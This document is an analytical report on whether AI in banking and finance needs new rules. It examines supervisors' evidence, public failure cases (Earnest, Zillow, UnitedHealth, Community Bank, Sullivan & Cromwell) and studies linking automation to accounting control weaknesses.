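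The findings also depend on how supervisors collect information. A questionnaire tends to show what firms have set up, such as committees, policies and named owners. Supervisors who examine the files can check whether firms use these arrangements. Firms in the British survey rated 62 percent of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16 percent as high, but these are their own ratings. The example bank might have rated its invoice agent as low in good faith, because bookkeeping has little direct effect on customers, until the auditor found the software invoices.

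The reviews show that control is uneven, which counts against the simple claim that firms manage well on their own. None of them compares similar firms with and without AI-specific rules, so they can't show that written rules would have closed the gaps.

### How far the evidence can go

Firms that answer a voluntary survey may be better run than those that don't. Suppose a supervisor surveys 200 firms, half of which control AI well. If 80 of the good firms reply and only 40 of the others, two thirds of the replies will come from firms with good control, although the true share is half. Supervisors' choice of firms can also skew the findings. The industry looks worse than it is if they visit firms where they expect trouble, and better if they invite leading banks to share their methods.

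Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a supervisor picked 20 banks at random and found no serious weaknesses, the formula used for invoices would support only the conclusion, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 14 percent of all banks have a serious weakness (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Supervisors rarely pick banks at random, so even that limit usually would not hold.

Self-reporting has another weakness that a larger sample would not fix. When the example bank answers a questionnaire, its staff work from the inventory, so their answers would be honest but would also omit the warehouse tool that nobody mentioned to the auditor. A supervisor would probably have to visit the bank to find it.

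The foreign findings are also two years old. In the British survey, 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The reviews therefore describe controls for systems that mostly advised people. A bank that correctly reported in 2024 that a clerk approved every output may now have an agent that posts 160,000 invoices a year without a clerk's approval.

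US supervisors could publish combined figures without naming anyone, such as the share of examined banks with a complete AI inventory, or the share that had tested an agent after last changing its model. The OCC has in the past published totals of its formal findings by type of risk, but under its November framework it does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A finding about an unreliable invoice agent would therefore probably be counted under operational risk, where outsiders could not distinguish it from a finding about a failed payment system.

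## Whether failures came from missing rules or from rules not followed

Supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, but some failures become public through settlements, lawsuits and company filings. These cases are relevant to whether AI needs new rules. A new rule might have changed little if a law, a contract or the company's own policy already required the control that would have prevented the failure. The case for a new rule is stronger if nothing required that control.

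### Earnest's student loans

Earnest Operations lends mainly to students and to graduates refinancing student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and to change how it uses AI in lending. The allegations and terms are in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement in place of a lawsuit. Earnest denies the allegations and settled without admitting them.

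Earnest's first model for refinancing was simpler than the example bank's credit score. Staff chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, a US government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and repayment record could get different scores because one had attended a college with a higher default rate. The office alleges that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, before anyone assessed whether they could repay.

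A lender can check a variable like this by comparing approvals and interest rates across racial groups with and without it in the model. The office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for such differences. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has prohibited racial discrimination in lending since the 1970s, but it doesn't specify when or how a lender should test a model. SR 11-7 described regular testing, but it was guidance for banks, and Earnest isn't a bank.

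In other alleged failures, Earnest broke its own written rules. Its policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters overrode the models at their own discretion, with no set way of recording why. An underwriter could give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, whatever the score. Another policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the fair lending policy, but the officer never received any.

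Earnest's rejection letters raised a similar problem. US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and Earnest's staff picked them from a drop-down menu. At times the menu left out educational variables that the models used, so staff chose some other reason. When Earnest later had a model generate the reasons, it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to give a reason without being able to see why the credit model had rejected the applicant.

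The office also alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model applied the underwriters' inconsistent judgments to every applicant.

Under the settlement, Earnest must keep an inventory of its underwriting models, including their training data, parameters and dates of use. It must test them for fair lending every year and after events such as a model update. It must also use interpretable models, keep decision records for four years and stop using the college default rate. Its first compliance report can come as late as 330 days after the settlement takes effect, and annual reports follow for three years. Much of this resembles SR 11-7, but the settlement binds a lender outside the banking system. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, points out that Massachusetts needed only its existing statutes to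 obtain these terms.

### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, the property listings company, started buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell. It used its Zestimate, a computer-generated estimate of a home's value, as "a starting point", a spokesperson said in CNN Business' *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*. It was harder to forecast what each home would sell for three to six months later.

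In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and lost about $304 million on its home-buying programme, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow announced in November that it would close the programme and cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400. The programme's loss for the whole year was $881 million, according to GeekWire.

The relevant control compares forecasts with actual sale prices and limits purchases when the gap grows. This takes months, because the first sales come months after the purchases. Suppose the forecasts were 5 percent too high on homes costing $350,000, or $17,500 a home. If a company buying at Zillow's pace took one quarter to notice, it would have lost about $169 million. With a limit of 3,000 homes a quarter until the forecasts had proved accurate, it would have lost about $53 million.

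No rule required such a limit. SR 11-7 had described the comparison, which it called outcomes analysis, ten years earlier, but only for banks. The accounting rules did apply, and they seem to have worked, since Zillow wrote down homes it expected to sell for less than it had paid. Internal control over financial reporting is meant to make sure investors learn of a loss like this, but it doesn't stop managers from making the purchases.

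People close to the company disagreed about the cause. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than Zillow expected, Fortune (2021) reported. Employees blamed managers' "overexuberance", according to RealTrends (2022). Both explanations have some support. Resale prices in the fourth quarter were better than Zillow had expected, and its write-downs were $160 million below the midpoint of its own estimate, so its forecasts had gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic. But Zillow had also projected $20 billion of annual revenue from the business, which gave it a strong reason to keep buying homes while its forecasts were in doubt. Better validation would have helped with the forecasts, but someone also needed the authority to halt purchases.

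### UnitedHealth's decisions on care after hospital

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, whose Medicare Advantage plans provide government-funded health cover for older Americans. The case is the best-known lawsuit over automated claims decisions, and it is still undecided. The families allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors' judgment and cut off care that patients needed after leaving hospital. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) also alleges that UnitedHealth avoided the cost of having professionals review each claim, and that it knew nobody would hold it accountable for wrongful denials.

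If the allegations are true, the missing control was a real review by a clinician, and the main issue left in the case is whether anything required one. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims, including those based on state statutes, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The families are therefore relying mainly on promises in UnitedHealth's own policies, and they don't need a law on AI to win.

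In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, fully or partly granting six of the families' seven categories of request (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The families can now ask how the tool works and whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The order doesn't decide who is right (HMP Global, *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers*, 2026). In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

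The documents may not show how well reviewers checked the predictions because, as with the example bank's clerks, the number of overrides alone isn't enough to tell. To find out, somebody would have to take a sample of the patients' files and decide each case again without seeing the prediction.

### An unauthorised tool at a bank, and unchecked citations at a law firm

On 5 May 2026, Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, discovered that an employee had entered customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth into an AI application that the bank had not authorised. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, decided two days later that the incident was material and reported it to the SEC on 11 May, according to Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini identifies the report as the first such cybersecurity filing to result from unauthorised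 use of an AI tool rather than an outside attack.

The employee had no permission to use the application, so the weakness was in enforcement, and a new rule against it would not have helped. A bank can block unapproved AI websites on its computers or prevent Social Security numbers from being copied into them. It can also approve a safe tool for the same job, because people usually use unapproved AI to save time.

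The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had a more elaborate policy. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to the firm's letter to a court, quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the firm apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion containing citations that AI had invented.

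The firm's separate process for reviewing citations also missed the errors, along with other errors that seem to have been partly or wholly manual, according to the passage of the letter that Above the Law reproduces. Although accounting differs from legal filing, the example bank could fail in the same way. It could train every clerk to verify the agent's work and still have no evidence that a clerk had opened a particular invoice. The clerks would be trained once, but 800 invoices arrive every day. After the incident, the law firm was considering whether to strengthen its training and its review. Strengthening the review seems more likely to help, because the training had already covered this exact mistake.

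### Why accounting failures rarely name AI

In financial reporting, by contrast, companies rarely, if ever, blame a material weakness or a restatement (a correction of published accounts) on an AI system in their filings. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) examines 3,307 annual reports, 238 of which disclosed a material weakness. The five most common themes were missing documentation, too few skilled accountants, IT and access problems, poor separation of duties, and inadequate disclosure controls. The report mentions AI only as background, for instance where small accounting teams were upgrading their systems to prepare for it.

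Restatements don't suggest a wave of AI errors either. They fell by almost a fifth in 2025, continuing a long decline (Hood, 2026, *Financial restatements drop 18%*). Meanwhile, the share of companies mentioning AI in their annual reports rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 51 percent in 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025).

Surveys suggest more AI errors than filings do. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports on a survey by Workiva, which sells software for preparing company reports. In it, 26 percent of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board. That figure may include errors in board presentations, which aren't errors in the accounts. Even so, the gap between a quarter of executives and almost no filings is too wide for the survey's wording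 alone to explain.

Part of the explanation is probably that the losses are small. In an EY survey of 975 executives at companies with sales above $1 billion, nearly every company that had introduced AI reported some loss from it, totalling an estimated $4.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025). That averages about $4.5 million each, less than half a percent of sales. A few companies may have lost far more, but the average loss would usually be well below what an auditor treats as material. Companies also correct many errors before they publish their accounts, so those errors never lead to restatements.

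A company could also disclose a serious AI error without mentioning AI. If the example bank disclosed the weakness behind its $48 million of misbooked software, it could accurately say, in the words of a real company that KPMG quotes, that it had failed to maintain "effective controls over the classification and presentation of general ledger accounts". Readers would not learn that an agent had made the entries. Bloomberg Government's *Financial Software Firm FactSet to Tackle Accounting Weakness* (2026) reports that FactSet, a financial data company, told investors in January 2026 that a material weakness remained in certain IT processes. A company whose AI agent had caused such a weakness could report it in the same terms.

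The databases that researchers use also don't show whether AI contributed to a weakness. Audit Analytics, which supplied KPMG's data, sorts weaknesses into coded categories such as journal entries, late reconciliations and IT security. *Does automation improve financial reporting?* (Ashraf, 2024) uses 16 of these categories, and none of them names AI. SEC rules require a company to disclose a material weakness, but not whether AI contributed to it. Community Bank's case became public as an AI incident because a separate rule requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days. No similar rule covers an agent that posts to the wrong account.

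The clearest link so far between AI and misstated accounts comes from people lying about AI. The SEC accused the chief executive, finance chief and audit committee chair of a young company of misstating what its AI software could do so that the company could book revenue before listing its shares, according to BCLP's *Artificial intelligence stays in the SEC's cross hairs* (2025). The rules on revenue already prohibited this. The audit committee was one of the controls that should have caught it, but the committee's chair was part of the scheme if the SEC is right.

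### Companies that automated and had fewer weaknesses

Companies seldom publish both the controls around a working AI system and its error rate, so well-documented successes are even harder to find than well-documented failures. The best evidence that automation can work comes from comparing many companies.

Ashraf studied 25,604 annual observations of US listed companies from 2009 to 2019. Companies must report material changes to their internal controls, and Ashraf searched those reports for terms such as "automation" and "machine learning". One system, at Solo Cup, automated the review and approval of vendors, purchase orders and spending, much as the example bank's agent handles invoices. After a company introduced automation, its odds of having a material weakness were 61.8 percent lower. For a company with the average 5 percent chance of a weakness, that means a chance of about 2 percent.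 Within particular areas of accounting, such as expenses and payables, weaknesses generally became less common in the area that the company had automated.

Companies may, however, automate because something has already gone wrong. Ashraf also matched companies that automated with similar ones that didn't. Before automating, the first group was about 22 percentage points more likely to have a weakness. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 17 points. Some of those companies would surely have repaired their controls anyway, and automation may have been only part of the repair. Ashraf tested for this and still found an improvement, but no statistical check can fully separate the effect of the new software from that of managers' new attention to controls.

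Ashraf also found that oversight weakened over time. Companies paid higher audit fees and their audit committees met more often in the first years after automating, but both measures fell in later years. When a company disclosed a weakness in those later years, its share price dropped more sharply than usual. This suggests that auditors and directors relaxed once the software seemed reliable, and that the failures they missed were larger. Relaxing was more reasonable then than it would be with a language model agent, because most of this automation followed fixed rules.

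Two studies of AI specifically have mixed results. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured Chinese listed companies' spending on AI assets, using 41,725 annual observations. Companies with modest spending had a lower risk of control deficiencies than those with little or none, but beyond a certain point, risk rose with spending. The rise was smaller at companies that had a chief information officer or received more attention than usual from their auditors. As in Ashraf's study, oversight seems to matter most where a company automates most.

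*Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, by Park, Wu and colleagues, uses US data from 2010 to 2022 to compare AI in a company's internal processes with AI in the products it sells. AI in internal processes was associated with lower audit fees and more disciplined reporting. AI in products made later restatements more likely, but it did not make material misstatements more likely. Park and colleagues take this to mean that auditors looked harder and found more errors, not that the accounts got worse. Counting only restatements could therefore make AI appear to cause errors that closer auditing had uncovered.

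### Sorting the cases by cause

Earnest appears twice in the table because the allegations point to two different causes.

| Case | Control that should have caught it | What already required it | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest, overrides and new criteria | Senior approval; a certificate to the compliance officer | Earnest's own policies | Staff did not follow them (alleged) |
| Earnest, college default rate | A test for unequal outcomes by race | The law banned discrimination but set no test | A duty too general to prompt a check (alleged) |
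| Zillow | A limit on purchases while forecasts were unreliable | Nothing, outside banking | No rule, and managers who kept buying |
| UnitedHealth | Individual review of each claim | Its contracts, according to the families | Staff did not follow them (alleged) |
| Community Bank | A block on unapproved AI tools | The bank had not authorised the tool | An employee got around the restriction |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | A check of every citation | The firm's policy | Staff did not follow it |
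| Company in the SEC case | Review by management and the audit committee | Accounting and securities law | Senior people broke the law (alleged) |

In five of the seven rows, an existing rule required the control. The way cases become public produces much of this pattern, so it is weaker support than it looks for the view that companies need to follow existing rules more than they need new ones. An attorney general can't bring a case unless somebody may have broken a law, and a family can't sue without a claim that a court will hear. Suppose companies have 100 AI failures, half of which break a rule. If one in ten of those becomes public, but only one in fifty of the others, the public will see five failures that broke a rule and one that didn't. Zillow's failure became known because the company was listed and the loss was too large to hide. A private company could have made the same bet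 and closed the business quietly.

Seven cases is also a small number compared with the hundreds of companies that reported losses in EY's survey, and three of the seven rest on allegations that no court has upheld at trial. A fourth, the UnitedHealth case, could still end with a finding that the company did nothing wrong. None of the seven involves an agent that posted entries to a ledger, and several concern older models or people who misused a chatbot. So the cases can't show which cause is more common, and they give almost no evidence of how often agents will fail.

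Individual cases can show what is possible, because one example is enough. A written rule can exist for years without anyone following it, as allegedly happened with the certificates at Earnest. Old statutes can also apply to an AI model without mentioning AI. Both points support keeping the existing frameworks. But the Earnest settlement also supports more specific rules, because the state found a general ban on discrimination insufficient and spelled out an inventory, a yearly test and the events that trigger another test.

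Earnest's case also supports the argument that a breach of a specific rule is easier to prove. Its policy on new criteria required a certificate, so investigators only had to ask for the certificates. Its guidance for underwriters was a five-page list of factors with no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could hardly violate that guidance, so a reviewer would struggle to prove a violation. A practitioner interviewed for Accounting Today's *Humans* sees the same gap in companies' AI controls, and says the control they most often lack is a clear definition of what the AI may do. At the example bank, "clerks should use judgment when reviewing the agent's postings" would resemble the five-page list, while anyone with access to the ledger can check whether "no agent posts a software invoice" was followed.
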